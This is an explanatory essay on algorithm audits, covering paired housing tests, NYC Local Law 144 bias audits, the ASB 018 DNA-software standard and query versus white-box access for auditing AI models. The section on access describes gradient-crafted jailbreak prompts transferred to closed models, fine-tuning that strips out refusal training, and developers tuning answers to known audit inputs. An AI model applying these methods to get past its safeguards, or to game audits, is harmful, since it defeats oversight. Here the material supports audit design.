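# Algorithm audits: how internal and external reviewers find problems, what they miss, and what this means for auditing AI models

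## What an algorithm audit is and who carries it out

An algorithm audit assesses a particular computer system against stated expectations so that someone is held accountable for the result. The system might score loan applicants, rank search results, recommend videos or write text. The expectations, which auditors call criteria, might come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own claims. Some companies audit their own systems, and others pay an outside firm. Journalists, academics and regulators also carry out audits, often without being invited.

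Many people use the word more loosely. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) found that it had come to mean almost any empirical study of an algorithm. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, uses it as an umbrella term for everything from checking paperwork to inspecting code. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly. Under that definition, the auditors must work separately from the team that built the system, although both may have the same employer. They must examine a real, named system or a close stand-in for it. For example, one audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source software it is built on. The work must also inform a judgement about that system, measured against expectations that the auditors state or imply.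 This excludes a paper that studies fairness in the abstract using a toy model its authors trained.

Ordinary testing can use the same methods as an audit, but engineers test to fix the product, and they set their own pass mark and may change it. Red-teaming means attacking a system to make it misbehave. Finding ten successful attacks is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the system meets a particular standard. A benchmark scores a system on a fixed set of tasks. A score of 87% is neither a pass nor a fail until someone specifies what the system is for and how many errors are acceptable for that use.

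*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, which measures a system's properties, verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and an audit, which is a systematic examination that gives other people assurance about claims or standards. An audit may draw on both evaluation and verification. Assurance also needs agreed criteria, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum warned that without common standards an audit can offer only advice.

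### Housing testers and accountants

The use of the word "audit" for software comes partly from tests for housing discrimination. In the 1950s, scholars and community groups in the United States began sending pairs of people to ask about the same home. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes how organisers match a white tester with, for example, a Black tester, assign both similar incomes and household details, and train them on the same script. The two contact the same agent separately, and each writes down what the agent said and showed. Since their profiles differ only in race, repeated differences in treatment suggest discrimination.

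The first national study, in 1977, ran 3,264 such tests in 40 metropolitan areas. Agents favoured the white tester 30% of the time when telling testers whether a rental home was available. Some of those differences were due to chance, so researchers subtract the share of tests in which the Black tester did better, which left a net gap of 19 percentage points. In a 2012 study with somewhat different methods, that gap was zero, though white testers were still able to inspect more homes slightly more often.

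Written applications made the method cheaper. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with invented résumés, a scale that Vecchione and colleagues single out. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. However, callbacks are only one stage of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 such studies, only 13 of which looked at job offers, and it found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

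In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using these experiments to test internet platforms. They opened with the case of SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, so the airline put its own flights first. The airline's president told Congress that this was the whole point of building the system. In 1984 US regulators responded by requiring reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

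Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would reveal much about a modern platform, because nobody can tell what a large program will do with personal data by reading its code. They preferred to give the platform inputs and observe what it does, as the housing testers did with landlords, using volunteers or software posing as users. They also noted that a housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of a search engine with 98% of a national market investigates a single company, which will probably resist.

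The other tradition comes from accounting and safety inspection. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) borrows the "criterion audit" from financial auditing. In this kind of audit, an independent outsider determines whether a system meets a set of observable conditions, and the system must meet all of them to comply. Since the 1960s, aerospace inspectors have audited how the parts of an aircraft work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) write in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that such audits require independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system.

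An auditor who runs experiments, as testers for housing discrimination do, can start from a suspicion and needs nobody's permission, but can rarely conclude that a system is sound. A compliance auditor can reach that conclusion if adequate rules exist and the company grants access. Much of the disagreement about what algorithm audits can achieve comes from people having different kinds of audit in mind.

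### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

An organisation's own staff carry out an internal review, or first-party audit. News outlets reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Staff can usually see the code and the data, and they can raise problems before launch. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for internal audits at that stage. But the public rarely sees the findings of internal audits or learns whether managers acted on them.

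In a commissioned audit, or second-party audit, the organisation hires outsiders. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, contracted academics who examined its code and ran it on deliberately biased data. They published their method and results, which few clients allow. When Pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", other researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. A hired auditor can get inside access and bring outside expertise, but depends on the client for income and often for permission to publish.

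Independent, or third-party, auditors have no contract with the company they audit. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that the company Northpointe sold to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. ProPublica needed no approval to publish. But outside auditors are limited to the data they can collect, and in the United States automated collection has carried legal risk. Regulators have better access because they can compel disclosure. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels paying higher commissions over the cheapest rates.

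Writers label auditors differently, which causes confusion. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", including hired firms. By that definition, even the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for large online platforms are internal. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for auditors the developer may be paying.

### The steps of an audit

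Suppose a bank uses a tool that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and refuses anyone below 60. Before auditors can write criteria for the tool, someone has to identify the harms it might cause, such as unfair treatment of an age group. Birhane and colleagues treat this as a separate stage. An auditor who never considers age could pass a tool that mistreats young applicants. In this example, the auditors settle on two criteria: no age group's approval rate may fall below four fifths of the rate for the group approved most often, and a loan officer must review every refusal, as the bank's website promises.

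The bank then decides how much access to give the auditors, which limits what they can find. It might let them submit made-up applications and see the scores, or it might let them examine the model and past decisions and talk to the staff who built the model.

The auditors then test the tool. In last year's records, it approved 60% of applicants over 40 and 42% of those under 25. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70, below the criterion's minimum of 0.80. The auditors also submit pairs of applications that are identical except for age, much as the housing testers did, to see whether age itself changes the score. For the second criterion, they check the review logs and find that loan officers overturned 2 of 1,000 refusals and spent about 40 seconds on each.

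Interpreting numbers like these still takes judgement. Younger applicants may have shorter credit histories, and someone has to decide whether that excuses the gap, and whether 40 seconds is long enough to count as a review. If the bank updated the tool in March and the records end in February, the auditors must also say whether their result applies to the tool now in use.

The report may go to the bank's managers, a regulator or the public, and who receives it affects how much pressure it puts on the bank. The bank can then retrain the tool, move the cutoff, dispute the method or do nothing. Someone has to repeat the tests afterwards to find out whether a repair worked.

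### Who audits, and what gets in the way

The closest thing to a full census of auditors is *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022). It identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or directly related to audits, collected 152 survey answers and drew on 10 interview sessions with leading figures. Only 56 respondents had personally taken part in an audit, including 12 internal, 16 commissioned and 11 independent auditors. Most auditors had devised their own methods, and only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. About three quarters checked accuracy, fairness and the quality of training data, while only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision.

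Auditors ranked reluctant companies and cost as their two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees attributed the reluctance to fear of liability, since a company that never looks for discrimination can say it did not know. An internal audit lead at a social media company said the reasoning was that "we're going to find a problem" and then have to fix it. No internal auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of commissioned auditors and 50% of independent auditors did.

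Access to an organisation did not ensure that it fixed the problems auditors found. Of 43 auditors, 28 lacked any commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems by a set date, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. Outsiders can seldom check an auditor's work. Most auditors favoured publishing at least some documentation, but when Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, only four linked to results. The survey is better evidence of which obstacles auditors face than of how common those obstacles are, because the percentages for each type of auditor rest on a dozen or so people, most respondents were American or European, and the survey predates the spread of chatbots.

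The vocabulary is still unsettled. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents, published from 2019 to 2024, on audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those that did did not specify what position or qualifications the auditor should have.

Birhane and colleagues compared the consequences of 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with those of audits from journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies and corporate reports. Academics mostly measured problems and published their findings. Among their audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability". Journalists' audits had the most concrete results, including a legal settlement that made Facebook stop using an audience-targeting tool for housing advertisements, and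 the end of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Civil society groups also brought about changes, often through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an order stopping algorithmic cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities.

This comparison probably makes journalism look more effective than it is. Birhane and colleagues compared two of its most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, with a broad range of conference papers, and the effects of news stories are easier to trace than those of papers. Their explanation is more persuasive than the ranking. Audits led to change when they named a specific target, made specific demands and reached people with the power to act. These factors seemed to matter more than whether the auditor had a contract or whether the audit came before or after launch.

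### General-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, is harder to audit than the bank's loan tool. The loan tool takes a form with a limited number of fields and returns a number, while a language model accepts any text, so even a very large set of tests covers only a small fraction of what users might type. A language model also has no single intended use. The EU's AI Act, in a passage Davis and colleagues quote, defines general-purpose models partly by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" inside many different products, and criteria that suit a homework helper may be useless for a medical assistant. New versions also arrive often, and developers adjust the surrounding software in between. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can be accurate when it is made and misleading in some respects within days or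 weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions each finding depends on and retire the finding automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

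## Setting the criteria an audit must test

The bank's auditors in the earlier example found a gap between age groups because someone had included age in their criteria. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, covers only race, ethnicity and sex. Yet the first case of algorithmic hiring bias to end in a settlement with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), in 2023, involved software that automatically screened out older applicants (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). An auditor could have followed every rule in Local Law 144 when examining that software without reporting the problem.

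An audit can also miss a problem that its criteria name, because of a formula, a rule about data or a vague verb in those criteria. Researchers have documented this for Local Law 144 and for ASB 018, a US standard for software that interprets DNA samples.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. According to its guidance page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use an automated tool to hire or promote people only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

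These duties fall on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the code and the training data. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) explains that the city has no jurisdiction over vendors based elsewhere. The law requires an independent auditor, meaning one with no financial stake in the tool or the employer. But the employer hires the auditor, so in practice the audit is commissioned.

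The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it above every other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Groves and colleagues read the definition as also excluding systems whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person chose the weights in order to discriminate.

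For a tool that picks applicants, the auditor calculates impact ratios as in the bank example, dividing each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who advance) by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 white applicants (30%) and 60 of 250 Black applicants (24%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four fifths, or 0.80, as evidence that a hiring procedure harms a group. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.80, and it would have been 0.79 if the tool had selected one fewer Black applicant. The EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio above 0.80 does not protect an employer from a discrimination claim.

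Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could post a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them. The city expected that publishing the ratios would lead applicants to avoid unfair employers and employers to demand better tools from vendors.

### How the ratio can mislead

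Many applicants leave questions about race and sex blank, and the auditor drops those applicants from the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every published audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several, for most of them.

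To see how much this matters, suppose that 50 more people applied in the example above and did not give their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 60 of 300, or 20%, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 110 of 300 and the ratio would rise to 1.22. In general, if the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

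*s* / (*n* + *x*)  ≤  selection rate  ≤  (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues divided both limits by the rate of the most selected group. In the audits that disclosed how many people were unidentified, most reported ratios were above 0.8. In the worst case, where every unidentified applicant belonged to the same group and the tool rejected them all, 70% could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that unidentified applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%, though they doubted this assumption would hold in practice. Both figures are shares of published ratios that the data are too incomplete to support, not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

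An employer can often narrow the range by counting how many of the unidentified applicants its tool selected. If the tool selected 5 of the 50 and all of them were Black, the ratio would be 0.72 instead of 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate for unidentified applicants, which the law does not require.

The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The invented figures below split the earlier example between a bank and a retailer.

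| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Retailer | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 250 (24%) | 0.80 |

The tool heavily disadvantages Black applicants at the bank and white applicants at the retailer, yet the pooled ratio is still at least 0.80. Either company could post that ratio. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a posted audit came from the employer that posted it, and under the law an employer could post an audit that used none of its own data.

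An auditor may use test data when an employer has too little data from real use, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to be similar across groups regardless of how the tool scores real people.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities in who gets selected, because employers set their own cutoffs, and many will be far higher than the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

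Auditors could interpret even the formula in different ways. The denominator comes from the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Most of those came from one auditing firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes made a different group the comparison group.

### How employers and the city applied the law

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers broke the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." An employer with no visible report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have put the report somewhere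 hard to find.

Employers have reasons to avoid publishing audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, although the law does not make clear whether each applicant counts as a separate violation. A discrimination suit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring one. Auditors described the same fear of liability to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, but here the law adds to it by making the results public.

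Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, in the second half of 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The sample was small, some published auditors declined to take part, and some of the researchers belonged to groups that had submitted comments on the city's draft rules. But auditors work with employers that never publish anything, and a search of websites would miss those employers.

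Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits that did appear. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many reports. With so many ratios per report, a single low one is weak evidence of discrimination, especially for a small group, where chance alone can change the ratio a lot.

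Companies nevertheless presented the results as evidence that their tools were fair. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Critics call this audit washing, which means using a weak audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system. Without anyone lying, a company can obey Local Law 144, publish a correct calculation and still leave applicants believing that the audit has shown the tool to be fair.

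In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. Operators at the city's helpline correctly routed only three of the 12 test calls made by the Comptroller's staff. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

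The agency promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By April 2026 the law firm Gibson Dunn was warning clients of an "aggressive enforcement posture". In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described the agency's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief, a newspaper for the city's public employees, reported in October that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. The agency is thus better placed to find employers that never commissioned an audit, but the law still lets an employer publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

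Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice that AI is in use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Illinois law bans discrimination directly, whereas New York City requires that it be measured.

### ASB 018 and DNA software

Local Law 144 prescribes a formula in detail, whereas ASB 018 leaves most of the testing to the laboratory's judgement. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board published ASB 018 in 2020 for probabilistic genotyping software, which crime laboratories use when a sample contains DNA from several people or too little DNA to read easily.

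An analyst gives the software data from the crime scene sample and from a suspect, along with an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed divided by its probability if only unknown people did. A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed. A false positive is a ratio above 1 for someone who did not contribute, and a false negative is a ratio below 1 for someone who did.

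Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory must test it on its own samples. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat these tests as audits in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*. They are internal reviews, because the laboratory that wants to use the software runs them. Federal judges have excluded DNA results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested, and in *United States v. Anderson* the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

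Jin and colleagues found five public audit reports, all on a program called STRmix, and compared them with every requirement in the standard. When they read ambiguous wording in the way most generous to the laboratory, all five complied. The researchers then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and found that the audits fell short of those aims at every stage from scope to documentation. The table lists some of the wording that allowed audits to comply without meeting the aims.

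| Wording in ASB 018 | What it left open | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy and error rates | What error rate is acceptable | Maryland's laboratory found up to 1.3% false positives and 16% false negatives, and concluded that the software performed "as expected" |
| "Consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors | Whether to measure how such mistakes change the error rates | Two laboratories measured error rates using the true number, which an analyst on a real case does not know |
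| Perform "sufficient" studies | How many samples are enough | To check whether repeated runs agree, one laboratory used a single four-person mixture and another used eight mixtures |
| Determine "limitations" | What a limitation is, and whether to state it | No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample |

The number of contributors to a sample matters because analysts often get it wrong. In one New York City audit, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the laboratory reported several false negatives among such samples. The laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice the odd intermediate results and correct them, but it never tested whether analysts do. If a laboratory gives its software the correct number of contributors, it tests only the software, even though courts rely on the software and the analyst together.

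The layout of the standard also caused problems, because it puts accuracy and error rates in one requirement and the use of samples that resemble real casework in another. A laboratory can satisfy both without measuring error rates on difficult samples. All five laboratories measured accuracy only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest, although the standard treats simple two-person mixtures as suitable too. The standard also requires samples to represent the range the laboratory intends to analyse, but it does not require the laboratory to state that range, so outsiders cannot check whether the samples represent it.

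This study is good evidence of what the standard's wording permits, but much weaker evidence of what laboratories generally do. Jin and colleagues had five such reports and expect around 100 to exist, since 91 US laboratories use STRmix. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's contains a claim of compliance. A stricter assessor might have failed some of them. Two of the researchers also testify regularly as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence. Still, if laboratories could meet the standard with audits they had finished before it existed, the standard did not require them to change much.

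### Flexible criteria and fixed thresholds

There are sensible reasons to write flexible criteria. A laboratory that only handles two-person samples has no need to test five-person mixtures. Auditors sometimes have to make judgements that no drafter could foresee, and people are more likely to adopt a standard that fits the way they already work. Fixed thresholds also have faults. Groves and colleagues report that critics of the four-fifths rule call it an arbitrary bureaucratic compromise with no grounding in evidence. In the hiring example, a single applicant moved the ratio across the threshold. Companies can also aim for a known threshold, and an auditor who can choose among several datasets may pick one that gives a passing result.

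When nobody sets a threshold before the test, the audited organisation can decide afterwards that any result was acceptable. This is how 16% false negatives came to be described "as expected". One of the New York City reports described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which draws on its authors' experience of conducting Local Law 144 audits, says that criteria must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets them. "Address accuracy" is too vague for this, because almost any test would satisfy it.

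Precise rules for one part of an audit do not make up for vague rules elsewhere. Local Law 144 specifies exactly how to do the calculations, but it leaves employers to decide whether their tool is covered, allows the data to come from other companies, and attaches no consequence to the result.

Jin and colleagues propose a compromise that answers most of the arguments for flexibility. A standard can require each laboratory to declare its acceptable error rate and types of sample, leaving the choice of both to the laboratory. The declarations must be specific enough for a test to prove them wrong, and the laboratory must also say who will do which part of the work. Jin and colleagues also want people other than the standard's users to help write it, including defence lawyers, who have a strong incentive to look for gaps. A laboratory could still choose a lax threshold, but it would have to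 declare it openly, and a defence lawyer could ask about it in court. Nobody has yet shown that standards written this way produce better audits, but the proposal directly addresses the failures in the five reports, most of which came from things that laboratories never had to state.

Some harms justify a minimum threshold set by law, even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. When the people affected cannot see or challenge an audit, as most job applicants can't, they cannot contest the threshold it used. A legal minimum then protects them better than disclosure does.

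### Criteria for general-purpose models

Auditors of general-purpose AI models have no agreed standard comparable even to ASB 018, so they often test the developer's own claims. This approach needs no new law and holds the developer to its word, and the developer can hardly object that the test is irrelevant.

Many such claims would need rewriting before anyone could test them. Suppose a developer says its chatbot "reliably refuses" to help with making weapons. "Reliably" is as vague as "sufficient" in the DNA standard. An auditor could test the claim that a named version of the model refuses at least 99% of a set of requests written by outside experts, with each request tried ten times. Any lower rate would count as a failure. The developer and auditor would have to agree on these terms before the test, or the developer could call a 95% refusal rate "as expected".

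The developer also chooses which claims to make. If it says nothing about whether its chatbot encourages emotional dependence in lonely users, an auditor who tests only the developer's claims has no reason to test for it, just as an auditor under Local Law 144 has no reason to look at age. A cautious company may learn to avoid precise claims, because an audit could show that it failed to meet them. Jin and colleagues warn that standards defined by the audited party can lend credibility to an inadequate system, and a list of the developer's own claims is such a standard. Auditors can reduce this risk by adding criteria from people who could be harmed and by listing the important risks that no claim covers.

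New York City may soon face this problem again. In September 2026, the city council speaker presented bills that would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). For that requirement to work, someone would have to define what counts as failure, which Local Law 144 never did.

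## What auditors are allowed to see

The bank's auditors found the gap in approvals by examining last year's records, and they tested the effect of age itself by submitting made-up applications. They needed both kinds of access. The table shows what six kinds of access would let auditors learn about the loan tool. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and internal activity is what it computes with them as it processes an input.

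| What auditors can use | A question they could answer | A question they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as refusal letters that applicants share | Has the tool refused anyone with a good income and no debts? | How common are such refusals? |
| Controlled queries, meaning inputs the auditor designs | Does the score change if only the applicant's age changes? | Do younger and older borrowers with the same score repay equally often? |
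| Logs and outcome data | Do younger and older borrowers with the same score repay equally often? | Would the applicants the bank refused have repaid? |
| Source code | Does the program apply the cutoff of 60 to everyone? | Which patterns did the model learn from past loans? |
| Weights and internal activity | Can the model work out an applicant's age from other details? | Did the bank know about the age gap before launch? |
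| Documents and staff | Did the bank's own tests find the gap, and who approved the launch? | Does the tool now behave as the documents describe? |

The kinds of access lower in the table do not replace the ones above them. For example, an auditor who has read every document still has to run the tool to find out what it does.

### A health score that predicted spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much outcome data can add to an audit. The study examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to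 consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure readings, and insurance claims that showed what each patient's care had cost. They also knew which data went into the score and what the maker had trained the algorithm to predict. The hospital, a customer of the maker, gave them this access. They had no contact with the maker until they had finished.

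They then checked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups, a property called calibration. If *R* is the score and *Y* is an outcome, a calibrated score satisfies

E[*Y* | *R*, Black]  =  E[*Y* | *R*, white]

A score passes this test if patients with the same score have the same average outcome *Y*, whatever their race. The result depended on the choice of *Y*. When Obermeyer and colleagues used the following year's medical costs, the averages roughly matched. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. When they used illness instead, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

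The maker had trained the score to predict costs, as was normal in the industry. The reasoning was that sicker patients need more care and so cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, to discrimination, and to lower trust in the health system. Because less was spent on Black patients' care, a score that accurately predicted costs understated how sick they were.

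The researchers estimated the size of the effect by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better score should achieve less than that in a hospital, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance. When the researchers trained their own models, the highest-scoring group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black if it predicted chronic conditions. The maker later confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. In a joint trial with the researchers, predicting a mix of health and costs reduced the bias by 84%.

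An auditor limited to queries would probably have passed the original score. The usual paired test would submit two patient records, identical except that one was marked Black and the other white. Both would have received the same score because race was not an input. After many more queries, the auditor might have noticed that the score rose with past spending and suspected a problem. To confirm it, the auditor would have needed medical records showing how sick real patients with each score were. The code and weights did not contain that information.

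### Are queries enough for AI models?

With general-purpose models, the debate is mostly about whether auditors need to look inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets auditors inspect the weights and internal activity and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Much of the health researchers' access was of this last kind.

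Casper and colleagues point out that querying a model can reveal failures, but no finite number of queries can prove that it has none. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs to try. If a developer knows which inputs they will use, it can change the model's answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access lets auditors search for failures with less guesswork. They can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would move the model towards a chosen bad output, and change the input accordingly. This is harder with text than with images, because words cannot change by tiny amounts, but researchers have found workable approximations. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person writing test questions is very unlikely to try them. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude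 2 by using this method on an open model, then sending the resulting prompts to the closed ones. Auditors can therefore sometimes work around a lack of white-box access.

Fine-tuning, or further training, on a few examples can reveal whether a capability is absent or only hidden. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have almost entirely undone that training with a small number of harmful examples. A model that refuses all questions about a dangerous subject may therefore still be able to answer them. This matters if someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

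Internal activity can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries, the auditor can only collect answers that look unbiased. Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't tell, the model probably isn't adapting to that information. This inference depends on how good the classifier is, though, and they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

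Their paper shows that white-box access allows more kinds of tests. It is weaker evidence of how many more problems an auditor would find in practice, because it surveys techniques, many of them demonstrated on image models or small language models. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and so has an interest in deeper access. Auditing games, in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and see who finds it, test the benefit of deeper access more directly.

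Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least have black-box access, meaning the ability to query a system and see its outputs, and that full access to how the system was made is often unnecessary. Auditors can run the same test on many systems and repeat it after a developer changes its training method. Querying also costs less than a deeper inspection, allows auditors to test hypothetical cases before launch, and protects trade secrets. The results show what the system does, whereas a flaw in the training data may or may not affect the finished product. Cen and Alur concede that queries don't reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, and may not provide what an injured person needs in court.

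Cen and Alur propose deciding how much further access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the system complies with the law, and whoever disputes it has to provide evidence. Once everyone agrees on the presumption and the tolerable error rates, working out what evidence the test needs becomes a statistical problem. If the presumption were that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise, the developer would have to provide the evidence, and would have more reason to give auditors access.

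Under this approach, an auditor of the health score would have looked beyond queries, because testing whether patients with equal scores are equally sick requires medical records. The access an auditor needs depends on the criterion, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cheap, repeatable queries combined with outcome data are a sensible default for a city checking hundreds of similar hiring tools. The case for white-box access is much stronger when the audit covers a few powerful models whose worst failures may be rare and deliberately hard to trigger.

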